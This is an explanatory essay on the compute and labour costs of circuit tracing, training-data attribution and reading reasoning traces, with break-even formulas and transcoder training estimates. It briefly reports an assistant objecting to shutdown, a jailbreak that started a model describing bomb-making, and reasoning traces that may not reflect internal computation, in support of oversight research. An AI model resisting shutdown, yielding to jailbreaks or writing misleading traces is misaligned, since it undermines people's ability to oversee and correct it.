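# Fixed and marginal costs of circuit tracing, training-data attribution and reading reasoning traces

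## The three methods and the two kinds of cost

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Training automatically sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that its behaviour depends on. No engineer writes down what the weights come to encode, so when a model does something odd, its developers cannot look up the reason in the code. They can look for it in three other ways. Circuit tracing follows the computation inside the network. Training-data attribution searches for the training examples that made the behaviour more likely. The third method, which appears to take less work, is to read the reasoning trace (also called the chain of thought), the text that many recent models write while working towards an answer.

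Each of these methods takes some work before anyone asks a question and more work for each question, but the proportions differ greatly. A laboratory may have to train an auxiliary network before it can trace its first circuit, whereas someone reading traces can start at once. Developers also retrain their models, and new weights can make part of the earlier preparation useless. So the method that takes the least work for ten questions about one model may be a poor choice for ten thousand questions spread over five versions of it.

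### One refusal, explained three ways

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, which sport Michael Batkin plays. The question is harmless, but the model apologised and declined to answer, on the grounds that it had no definite record of a sports figure with that name.

A transformer language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the information at each position separately. Both read from the residual stream, a running vector at each position, and add their results to it. Single MLP neurons are hard to interpret because they tend to serve many unrelated functions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train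 a second network, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), to reproduce the MLPs' output from features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as the state of Texas. For a single prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the next token.

The graph for the first token of the apology had two competing paths. Features related to sport pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. That group was activated partly by features for unfamiliar names and partly by features that fire on almost any exchange between a user and an assistant. Declining therefore seems to be the default, and recognising a name switches it off. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by artificially activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin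 question, and the model then named a seemingly random sport. This result supports the explanation, but the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which the researchers take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Training-data attribution would return a ranked list of training passages, each with a score. A common tool is the influence function, an estimate of how the model's output would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start from this formula for a training example z:

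influence of z ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, f for the log-probability that the model gives to its answer, and L(z, θ) for the loss on z, which is large when the model predicts z badly. ∇ marks a gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. It describes the curvature of the loss, which determines how far the weights would shift if one example counted slightly more in training. A large model's Hessian is too big to invert exactly, so Grosse and colleagues fit an approximation, EK-FAC, once per model.

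For the Batkin question, the top of the list might hold dialogues in which someone declines to guess about a stranger, though this is speculation. The refusal appears to come from finetuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When Lindsey and colleagues used Haiku as a plain text predictor, it completed the sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball". Grosse and colleagues analysed only pretrained models, and a search through pretraining text alone could easily miss the cause of the refusal. The closest published example concerns an assistant that objects to a shutdown. In a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. In a model with 810 million weights, the top passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer.

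A reasoning trace would contain the explanation in prose. The published Batkin exchange has no trace, but a model that reasons in writing might note that the name is unfamiliar and that a guess could mislead the user. A monitor (a person or a second model that reads traces) would then report the stated reason or answer a narrower question, such as whether the refusal was related to safety. The model would already have done almost all the work by writing the trace. How far the text can be trusted depends on monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict properties of the behaviour from the trace. Some caution is warranted because Lindsey and colleagues report that circuit tracing sometimes exposes internal steps that are not clear from a model's responses.

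### Total cost, average cost and the break-even number

A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights, and a model version is a checkpoint that somebody releases or audits. The fixed cost F of a method is what an auditor pays once for a given version, whatever the number of questions that follow. The marginal cost m is the extra cost of explaining one more behaviour once the setup exists. For K questions about one version, the total is

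C(K) = F + K m

and the average cost per question is F/K + m. The average falls as questions accumulate but never drops below m. At K = F/m the setup accounts for exactly half of the average, so past that point further questions bring the average down by less than half again, however many there are.

Suppose method 1 has the dearer setup and the cheaper questions. The two totals are equal when F₁ + K m₁ = F₂ + K m₂, which gives the break-even number

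K* = (F₁ − F₂) / (m₂ − m₁)

Method 1 has the lower total cost when K is above K*. If one method has both the lower fixed cost and the lower marginal cost, the formula gives a negative K*, and that method has the lower total cost at every K.

F and m can be in any unit as long as both use the same one, and the literature uses several. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, which computers use to represent decimals. FLOP counts measure the amount of computation regardless of the machine. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs these models. GPU-hours are closer to what an auditor pays, but a new chip does more computation in an hour than an old one. Elapsed time is a third measure, but it can be misleading because it doesn't account for how many chips were running.

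### A published break-even

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) worked out such a break-even point for an image classifier. As with a transcoder, the fixed cost is training an auxiliary network once, and each explanation then takes little compute.

The auxiliary network, AHA, produces an attribution map, which marks the pixels that the classifier's decision depended on. During training, the researchers blank out parts of each image in the order AHA ranks them and adjust AHA so that the classifier's confidence collapses as early as possible. They also do the reverse, restoring the highest-ranked parts first. Training AHA against one classifier, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, takes about 4.5 hours on four GPUs. Each map then takes 0.016 seconds. The rival methods have no such training stage and do all their computation separately for each image. The slowest,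 MDA, runs a new optimisation for each image, which takes 13.645 seconds.

Training lasts 16,200 seconds, so the break-even number is 16,200 / (13.645 − 0.016), or about 1,190 maps, which matches the published result. Compared with TIS, a faster method, the break-even number is about 14,070. The last two columns below are calculated from the published times. One counts all four training GPUs, and the other gives the elapsed hours for 50,000 maps, the number of images in the set Schinagl and colleagues used for testing.

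| Method | Seconds per map | AHA breaks even after (published) | Same, counting four GPUs | Hours for 50,000 maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 13.645 | 1,190 | 4,750 | 189.5 |
| TIS | 1.167 | 14,070 | 56,300 | 16.2 |
| ViT-CX | 0.860 | 19,190 | 76,800 | 11.9 |
| AHA | 0.016 | – | – | 4.7, with training |

The published figures compare elapsed training time on four GPUs with running time on one. That is reasonable for someone waiting for results, but for someone who rents GPUs by the hour, every break-even number is four times as high. Counting GPU-hours can also change the ranking. For 50,000 maps, AHA is the fastest of the four methods by elapsed time, yet it uses about 18.2 GPU-hours, more than TIS or ViT-CX. This correction is rough because the researchers trained on one type of GPU and timed the maps on another.

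The maps also differ in quality, which Schinagl and colleagues score by how sharply the classifier's confidence responds when the marked pixels are removed or restored. Plain AHA scores 0.473, a little below TIS at 0.496. Three extra optimisation steps per image raise AHA's score to 0.527, but they also raise its time per map to 0.547 seconds and its break-even number against TIS from 14,070 to 26,130. The larger number applies to an auditor who needs maps at least as good as those from TIS. AHA has no break-even number against LeGrad, an older method that needs no training and only 0.006 seconds per map. LeGrad takes less time at any volume, so the only reason to choose AHA over it is that AHA's maps score higher (0.473 against 0.400).

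### Several versions and the refit share

Now let the developer release V versions of the model. The refit share r is the fraction of the fixed cost that the auditor must pay again for each new version, from 0 if everything carries over to 1 if nothing does. With Q questions in total across all versions, the cost becomes

C = F + (V − 1) r F + Q m

This assumes that a full setup would cost the same for every version and that m stays constant. Both assumptions fail if the new model is larger.

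If each version receives k questions, the average cost per question approaches rF/k + m as versions accumulate. The initial setup cost is spread over more and more questions, so its share of the average shrinks toward zero, while the recurring part, rF, is spread only over the questions that one version receives before the next replaces it. At r = 1, the full setup cost recurs with every version, so the questions about that version alone have to justify it. At r = 0, the setup cost can be spread over the questions about all versions.

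For the image explainer, r can determine whether AHA or MDA takes less time. By calculation, five versions with 1,000 images each take MDA 68,225 seconds in total, while AHA takes 16,280 seconds if r = 0 and 81,080 seconds if r = 1. The two methods tie at r ≈ 0.8. AHA is slower at r = 1 even though the total of 5,000 images is more than four times the break-even number of 1,190, because no single version reaches that number.

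Schinagl and colleagues list as a limitation that each new target model requires retraining, which means r = 1. They also tried skipping the retraining by applying an explainer trained for ViT-B/32, a related classifier, to ViT-B/16. It scored 0.650, against 0.715 for a purpose-built explainer, and three refinement steps per image raised its score to 0.739. On a second measure, which takes into account the strength of the marking as well as its order, the same steps recovered much less, reaching 0.427 against 0.471 for the purpose-built explainer. The purpose-built explainer had no refinement in this comparison, so the first measure somewhat overstates the recovery. Still, the experiment shows that r is partly a choice, because an auditor can avoid the refit by using more compute per question or accepting worse answers.

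An auditor who reuses an old explainer to save money can get a plausible explanation that misses what changed in the model. In another test, the researchers finetuned the classifier on pictures of sunglasses with a small white circle added, so that it learned to rely on the circle. The explainer trained on the old version, applied without refinement, still marked the usual features of sunglasses. The map shifted towards the circle only after the refinement steps, which query the new model.

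### Costs that do not sort themselves

Two tests classify most costs. If a cost rises when one more question arrives, it belongs in m. If a result remains usable when the weights change, the part of F spent on it has a refit share of 0. A setup usually has several components with different refit shares, and its overall r is the average of those shares, weighted by cost.

A cost that a batch of queries shares passes neither cleanly. To rank training passages, Grosse and colleagues compute a gradient for every candidate passage, and for the whole pretraining corpus that would cost as much as pretraining the model. The gradients of the passages do not depend on the question, though, so one sweep can serve many questions, provided that the questions are all present at the start. Compressed query gradients let the researchers hold hundreds of them in memory. If a sweep costs S, a batch holds B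 questions and each question costs a further q, then

C(K) = F + ⌈K/B⌉ S + K q

where the brackets mean rounding up. The total climbs in steps. A lone question pays the whole of S, a full batch of 100 pays S/100 each, and question 101 triggers a second sweep. The sensible convention is to count S/B + q as the marginal cost and to state B beside it, since a marginal cost from a full batch is of no use to an auditor whose questions arrive one by one. It would be a mistake to file the sweep under fixed cost. The next batch has to pay for it again even though the model is the same.

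Other costs are tied to the training corpus. One way to shorten the sweep is to keep only the passages that share distinctive words with the query. Grosse and colleagues did this with TF-IDF, a keyword score from search engines, and kept 10,000 passages per query. TF-IDF requires counting how many documents contain each token. This count is a fixed cost, and because it depends only on the text, it can be reused after the model is retrained on the same data. A collection of stored gradients has one entry per passage, but each entry also depends on the model's weights, so it goes out of date when the weights change, even if the corpus stays the same.

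Then there is the cost of setting up the investigation of a particular behaviour. An audit, in the sense used here, is an investigation of one behaviour of one model version, and it may take many queries. When Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know which features drive refusals of harmful requests in general, they generated graphs for 200 prompts from an existing test set and ranked the features by their average influence. Had no such set existed, somebody would have had to write it. Call that cost b. For A behaviours with n queries each, the total for one version is

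C = F + A (b + n m)

b is a fixed cost relative to a single graph but a marginal cost for the audit programme, because each new behaviour needs another prompt set. It should be counted once per behaviour and included in the cost of every method that uses the set. Prompts are plain text and carry over to the next model version, so repeating the same audit costs only n m, unless the developer has trained on the prompts in the meantime.

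Human labour is the largest omission from most published figures. The website Neuronpedia, which hosts interpretability tools, generates an attribution graph within a few seconds of a request. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite a report that an experienced circuit tracer needs roughly two hours per prompt to interpret the graph. If "a few seconds" means five to ten, interpreting the graph takes roughly a thousand times as long as generating it, and a marginal cost given only in GPU time leaves out almost all of the expense. The more recent pipeline in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) generates the graph by machine but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

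Labour can be a fixed or a marginal cost. Reading a graph is a marginal cost. Learning to use the viewing tool is a fixed cost, and the skill carries over to new model versions. Naming a feature is a fixed cost if the name goes into a shared store for later graphs, but a newly trained transcoder brings new features that need names. Automation can also replace labour with computation. Birardi and Paulo run four or five extra prompts per graph and group its features by fixed rules. They tested the groups by using them to change the model's answer about state capitals. Their groups worked for 40 of 49 states, and a human annotator's worked for 38. But when they moved from capitals to the names of painters, the share of successful changes fell from 72.8% to 18.9%, so automation has not eliminated the two hours of human work. It is best to report human hours separately and let readers convert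 between them and GPU-hours, since the prices of specialist time and computation move independently.

Failed attempts belong in the marginal cost. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a share p of attempts succeeds, and failures cost as much as successes, the cost per usable explanation is m/p, here four times m. At two hours of reading per attempt, this works out to eight hours per satisfying explanation, though the two figures come from different sources. The true number may be lower, because an experienced reader can abandon a hopeless graph early. It may also be higher for a given audit, because if the transcoder has no feature for the relevant concept, another attempt on a similar prompt will probably fail for the same reason. Failed training runs of the transcoder itself go into F.

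With success rates p₁ and p₂, the denominator of the break-even formula becomes m₂/p₂ − m₁/p₁, and K* counts usable explanations. A method with a very low marginal cost per question can lose its advantage if most of its answers are unusable.

### What counts as one question

K is a plain count in the formulas, which is accurate within one method, but the same K stands for different amounts of explanation in different methods.

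An attribution graph explains one target token on one prompt. The model's refusal to discuss Batkin is dozens of tokens long, and the graph covers only the first. This is a fair shortcut for Haiku, which very often begins refusals with "I", but longer behaviours need more graphs. In the same study, Lindsey and colleagues examined a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's safety training, that led the model to start describing how to make a bomb and then stop. They drew graphs for the first word of the answer, several of the words that followed and the "However" at which the model changed course, and compared these with a graph of an ordinary refusal.

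An influence query covers a prompt and its entire completion, so one query covers the full apology. The query's cost depends on how many training passages the auditor chooses to search, a factor that has no equivalent in circuit tracing. Two queries with the same wording can therefore differ in cost by orders of magnitude.

The unit of work for a monitor is a whole trace, and one reading can answer several questions about it. By contrast, *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) presents an attribution graph for a single token, the "Wait" that a reasoning model wrote after proposing 70 as its answer. The main contributors were features that promote words of hesitation, and the token "70" made no meaningful contribution. Someone reading the trace would have covered that "Wait" and everything around it in one pass, and would naturally have taken it for a doubt about the number.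 The graph takes far more work per token, but here it provides evidence against that interpretation.

The audit provides a common unit. If method i needs nᵢ queries to settle one behaviour, its marginal cost per audit is nᵢ mᵢ, and two methods break even after

A* = (F₁ − F₂) / (n₂ m₂ − n₁ m₁)

audits, with any failed attempts included in the n. The cost b of a prompt set cancels out if both methods use the same one. Published work seldom reports n, so a comparison between methods usually has to assume it, and the assumption can matter more than the measured costs. The ratio also presupposes that either explanation would do. A developer who wants to delete the examples behind an unwarranted refusal needs a list of training passages, and no number of cheap traces will produce one.

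## What it costs to train a cross-layer transcoder

Training the cross-layer transcoder takes most of the compute needed to set up circuit tracing. Ameisen and colleagues published compute estimates for only two models, but the architecture is simple enough that we can calculate the compute for others.

### Architecture and training loss

A CLT has one set of features for each layer of the model it imitates. At layer j, an encoder matrix Eⱼ reads the residual stream xⱼ and computes how active each feature is:

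aⱼ = JumpReLU(Eⱼ xⱼ)

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values alone. The CLT then predicts the output of the MLP at layer j from the features of that layer and of all earlier layers:

ŷⱼ = D₁ⱼ a₁ + D₂ⱼ a₂ + … + Dⱼⱼ aⱼ

Each D is a decoder matrix. D₁ⱼ, for example, maps the features of layer 1 to their contribution to layer j. A per-layer transcoder keeps just the last term, so each of its features writes only to its own layer.

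Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

loss = Σ ‖ŷⱼ − yⱼ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c w a)

The first sum, over the layers, measures how far each prediction is from the real MLP output yⱼ. The second, over all features, penalizes the CLT for using many of them at once. Here a is the feature's activation, and w is the length of the vector formed by joining all its decoder vectors end to end. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The researchers choose λ and c to set the strength of this penalty.

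### From parameters to GPU-hours

A feature needs d numbers for its encoder, where d is the width of the residual stream, and another d for every layer it writes to. A first-layer feature writes to all L layers and a last-layer feature to only one, so the average is about L/2. With N features in total, spread evenly over the layers, the number of parameters is

P ≈ N d (1 + L/2)

Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, make the prediction, and about four compute the gradients. For P parameters and T training tokens, the total is about 6PT FLOPs. This includes wasted computation on features that are inactive on a given token, because Ameisen and colleagues had not implemented the specialised code that would skip them.

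The formula agrees well with their two estimates for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) lists the 2B model, which has about 2 billion weights, with 26 layers and a width of 2,304. With 2 million features and 1 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the published figure is 3.8 × 10²⁰. For the 9B model, assuming 42 layers and a width of 3,584, the formula gives 7.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and the published figure is 6.9 × 10²¹.

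Ameisen and colleagues convert these totals to roughly 210 and 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, running at half its theoretical speed. Both conversions imply about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second. The 9B run takes 18 times as much compute as the 2B run, although the model has 4.5 times as many weights. The transcoder has 2.5 times as many features and trains on three times as many tokens, and each feature takes 2.4 times as much compute on each token because the model is wider and deeper.

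Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. The company has not disclosed Haiku's width or depth, so the cost of that run is unknown. The last two rows of the table are calculated by applying the same feature and token counts to two hypothetical models with the dimensions of Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 27B. The dollar figures use an illustrative price of $2 per H100-hour and scale in proportion to it.

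| Target model | Layers, width | Features | Tokens | CLT parameters | FLOPs by formula | H100-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26, 2,304 | 2M | 1B | 65 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 210 (published) | $420 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42, 3,584 | 5M | 3B | 394 billion | 7.1 × 10²¹ | 3,844 (published) | $7,700 |
| Hypothetical, smaller | 34, 2,560 | 30M | 16B | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 74,000 | $147,000 |
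| Hypothetical, larger | 62, 5,376 | 30M | 16B | 5.2 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 275,000 | $550,000 |

The larger hypothetical transcoder has almost 200 times as many parameters as a 27-billion-parameter model. Ameisen and colleagues increased training steps almost in proportion to the number of features, so doubling the features nearly quadruples the training compute.

### A measured run

These estimates assume that the GPUs run at half their theoretical speed, which is hard to achieve. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) presents an open-source library for training CLTs and reports a run on Llama-3.2-1B, a small 16-layer model from Meta. Training 65,536 features per layer on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, which is 136 GPU-hours, or $272 at the assumed price. By the formula, the run needs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which would take 19 GPU-hours at the speed Anthropic assumed,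 about a seventh of what the run actually took.

The true gap is probably wider, because CLT-Forge can skip inactive features by looking up and adding only the active features' decoder vectors for each token. The library switches to this method automatically when few enough features are active to make it faster. For a transcoder this wide, the threshold is about 100 active features, and the Llama run fell below it a third of the way through training. The GPUs therefore did less arithmetic than the formula assumes and still took longer.

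Training time is much closer to the formula's prediction in a simpler setup. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained per-layer transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B at a time, and most configurations took about three hours on a single H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The formula predicts 2.2 hours for 262,144 features with one decoder each. The match may be closer partly because a single GPU does not have to exchange data with others, but Draye and colleagues do not break down their 17 hours.

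If the larger hypothetical run were as inefficient as the Llama run, it would take about 1.9 million H100-hours and cost $3.9 million rather than $550,000. A laboratory with a dedicated engineering team should do better, but an outside auditor planning a first run would be unwise to budget for 50% efficiency.

### What the FLOP count leaves out

The transcoder learns from the model's activations, the values that pass into and out of each MLP. One pass through a model to compute them takes about 2 FLOPs per weight per token, so for Gemma 2 9B it adds less than 1% to the compute needed to train the CLT. Storing them is harder. Draye and colleagues put the activations for their 300 million tokens at about 20 TB. They reduced this to around 4 TB by rounding the values to 8 bits and compressing the files, but the rounding introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%. If storage scales with tokens,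 layers and width, the larger hypothetical run would produce about 11,000 TB uncompressed, or 2,200 TB with the same rounding and compression.

CLT-Forge can write activations to disk or recompute them during training. Recomputing needs no storage but repeats the work each time an activation is used. Writing them to disk is therefore another fixed cost, which breaks even once training reuses each activation often enough. Ameisen and colleagues shuffle their training data token by token and found that results were significantly worse without shuffling.

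Large transcoders also need fast connections between GPUs. The features don't fit on one chip, so each GPU holds a share of them and computes part of every prediction, and then the GPUs add their parts together. A CLT predicts all layers at once, so for the same number of FLOPs per GPU it sends L times as much data as a per-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues suggest dividing the decoders differently so that GPUs exchange only the active features, but they hadn't built this. Code that skips inactive features would cut the arithmetic by a factor of up to L/2, which would make communication between GPUs even more likely to be the bottleneck.

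Training also includes runs that nobody ends up using. Shabalin and Piotrowski report theirs in unusual detail. They trained five sets of per-layer transcoders covering every layer of Gemma 3 4B in about 140 H200-hours, or 28 per set. Their experiments on a single layer, varying the number of features, the sparsity and the random seed, took about 300 H200-hours, and a second training method took another 225 to 350. Altogether, they used 24 to 28 times as much compute as training one full set takes. This ratio overstates what an auditor would need, because the study was about transcoders themselves and most of its compute figures are overestimates. But it also leaves out exploratory runs that produced no reported result.

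A failed full-size run doubles the cost of training, and the cheapest protection is to experiment at a small scale first. Anthropic trained CLTs for Haiku with 300,000 to 30 million features. If each size had about three times as many features as the one before, and cost grew with the square of the number of features, all the smaller runs together would have cost about an eighth as much as the largest.

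The last step is to work out what the features mean. CLT-Forge automates much of this. It runs around 10 million tokens through the transcoder, saves the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and asks a language model for a description. With one request per feature, that is about a million requests for the Llama transcoder and 30 million for one the size of Haiku's. At one minute per feature, describing 30 million features by hand would take 500,000 hours.

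Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They examined features as they came up in graphs, which moves the labour from the fixed cost to the marginal cost. Even careful readers can mislabel features. While studying addition, the researchers first mistook a feature that detects a 6 being added to a 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They noticed only because arithmetic let them check the feature against every possible input, which is impossible for a feature related to, say, refusals.

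### Cross-layer against per-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder has 2Nd parameters, so a CLT with the same number of features takes (1 + L/2)/2 times as much compute to train. This ratio is 7 for Gemma 2 2B and 16 for the larger hypothetical model. A fair comparison would therefore use a per-layer transcoder with 7 or 16 times as many features as the CLT, respectively.

Ameisen and colleagues say that CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about equally well on others at the same training cost. Their explanation is that similar features tend to appear in successive layers. Per-layer transcoders have to learn each copy separately, but a CLT can learn one feature that writes to all of those layers. The CLT therefore needs far fewer features to perform equally well, which compensates for the higher cost of each feature.

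Graphs made with a CLT have shorter paths than those made with per-layer transcoders. On an analogy prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, the per-layer graph contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT graph merges them into features at the first layer. In one example graph, the average path from input to output is 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths leave less to read and are less likely to be broken by one missing feature. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output runs entirely through features rather than through unexplained error terms. In another example, it is 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. Both measurements compare transcoders with 10 million features each. In Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the CLT would have cost almost five times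 as much to train, so these numbers don't show that the CLT is better at equal cost.

There is less independent evidence, and it is less favourable. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares CLTs with per-layer transcoders on the image classifier ViT-B/32. CLTs matched or slightly outperformed per-layer transcoders when they replaced the computation only for the token that summarises the image, and the two were comparable when they replaced it for all tokens. Both performed worse when they replaced every layer for every token. The researchers continued with CLTs mainly because only CLTs show directly how a feature in one layer contributes to later layers.

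Even with a large training budget, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduces the model only partially. Anthropic's largest Haiku transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The error for the 18-layer model was about 11.5%. When the CLT replaced all of that model's MLPs, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded tokens that were easy for the model to predict.

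Shabalin and Piotrowski question whether wider transcoders are worth the money. They trained pairs of per-layer transcoders that differed only in their random seed and counted the features that appeared in both. Going from 32,000 to 1 million features made training about 32 times as expensive by the formula, but the number of shared features rose only from 9,800 to 22,000. In most configurations, more than half of the shared features closely matched a single neuron of the original MLP.

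An alternative is to use the neurons directly, which needs almost no setup. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a small linear correction to their output. The resulting model's text predictions were closer to the original model's than those of transcoder-based versions, although it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues, who did not use such a correction, had found neurons worse than transcoders on every measure. Neurons also tend to serve several functions when only moderately active, and they rarely represent specific two-word phrases, which transcoders pick up easily. For an auditor with few questions, avoiding the work of training a transcoder could still outweigh these weaknesses.

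### Circuits that come out too shallow

The property that makes CLT graphs short can also make them wrong. In the Copenhagen example, Ameisen and colleagues noticed that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers in the per-layer graph, but the CLT graph did not show this exchange. If the model works that way, the CLT graph misdescribes it.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, tests the problem on a tiny network whose workings are known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Four neurons in the first MLP compare the pairs. One of them computes a − b − 1 and outputs zero if the result is negative, so it is active only when a is +1 and b is −1. The single neuron in the second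 MLP adds the four outputs and subtracts 1, so the result is positive only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both MLPs perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure, none of its second-layer features became active. Eight first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of them detected the four input combinations for which the answer is yes and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph based on this CLT would show one step from inputs to answer, but the real network needs two, and removing its second-layer neuron breaks it. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network found both steps.

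The training loss favours the shortcut because activating another feature in a later layer adds a whole new term to the sparsity penalty, while letting an active feature write to more layers adds very little. Suppose a feature writes to nine layers with decoder vectors of length 1. Concatenated, these vectors have length √9 = 3, whereas the lengths for nine separate features would add up to 9. The loss measures only accuracy and sparsity, so nothing in it favours a CLT that preserves the intermediate step.

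Real language models show similar signs. In CLTs trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained the same way had roughly equal numbers in every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers compared explanations of why the model continues a standard software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph combined features for words about selling with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features responded in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb features, which made it look as if the model had simply memorised the licence.

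This case is weaker evidence than the toy model because nobody knows what mechanism Gemma uses. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right and the extra structure could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The two transcoders also came from different projects, so differences in training may explain part of the disagreement.

Readers who replied to the work questioned how much the toy result matters. One argued that a one-layer circuit can compute the same function, so a CLT that finds one may not be wrong. The researchers answered that a CLT is supposed to show how this particular network solved the task, which it did in two steps. Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they make wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and proposed testing the toy CLT on values other than +1 and −1. The researchers liked the idea but objected that two different circuits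 can agree on every input, as two methods of multiplication do. Both standards matter for an audit, because a developer needs correct predictions to know whether a model will fail on new inputs, and needs the intermediate steps to know whether it worked out an answer or recalled it.

Shabalin and Piotrowski provide separate evidence from two open-source CLTs, where the features that wrote most strongly to later layers were the least similar to any neuron in the original model. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The connections could still be faithful, since a feature that combines the work of several layers need not resemble a neuron in any one of them.

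Using more compute to train the same design is unlikely to solve the problem. When Ameisen and colleagues changed feature activations and compared the effects with those in the original model, larger CLTs were slightly less faithful than smaller ones. One proposed remedy is to penalise the decoder for each layer separately, which increases the penalty for writing to many layers. A reader who had tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. Another is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five, training the larger hypothetical CLT would take about 52,000 H100-hours instead of 275,000. The CLT could still skip steps within those five layers, and the researchers had not yet tested this approach systematically.

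### One setup behind every explanation

Unlike a mistake in reading one graph, a flaw in the transcoder affects every graph made from it, and repeating the analysis on similar prompts won't expose it. If the transcoder has replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table, a hundred graphs may all show the same lookup table, and researchers could easily mistake the graphs' agreement for confirmation.

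The simple cost model does not account for this risk. Every question that shares the fixed cost F also depends on the same transcoder, so an auditor who discovers the flaw after K questions has to repeat the setup and up to K analyses. The flaw will affect some analyses more than others. A graph that omits an intermediate step can still be useful if it correctly identifies which words in the prompt mattered, but a finding that the model memorised an answer is no longer useful if a step is missing.

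Interventions on the original model offer some protection. Each explanation needs its own interventions, so their cost belongs in m. They work best when they target the suspected missing step, for example by blocking the connection between two layers and checking whether the behaviour persists. Confirming that the features in the graph influence the output would not have revealed the problem with the toy CLT, because its first-layer features carry the information that determines the answer.

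Comparing the CLT with per-layer transcoders is a first check that takes fewer resources. With the same number of features, training a per-layer set for Gemma 2 2B takes a seventh of the CLT's FLOPs, or about 30 H100-hours on top of the CLT's 210. The comparison would not show which explanation is right, but the auditor could use clear disagreements to identify which graphs need an intervention.

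## What it costs to explain one output with an attribution graph

With a trained transcoder, explaining one output token takes a few seconds of computation and usually some hours of reading. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on an invented name. Their 18-layer research model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph is meant to show how the model produces that completion.

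### From prompt to tested explanation

The software runs the model on the prompt, records the residual stream at every layer and position, and uses the transcoder's encoders to find the active features. It then freezes two parts of the model at their values from that run: the attention patterns, which set how much each position takes from earlier ones, and the normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters a layer. With these frozen and features replacing the MLPs, everything between one feature and the next is linear, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

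Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the likeliest output tokens and for errors, meaning whatever part of an MLP's output the transcoder failed to reproduce. The contribution of a source feature s to a target t is

edge(s → t) = aₛ Σ dₛ(l) · gₜ(l)

where aₛ is the source's activation and dₛ(l) is the vector it writes to layer l. gₜ(l) is the gradient of the target's input with respect to the residual stream at that layer and at the source's position. The sum runs over the layers between source and target. A single backward pass, which works back through the model from t, gives gₜ for all layers and positions, and therefore every edge into t. The next target needs its own backward pass.

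The software then prunes the graph. It makes all edge weights positive, scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and collects them in a matrix A. Adding up the influence along paths of every length gives

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

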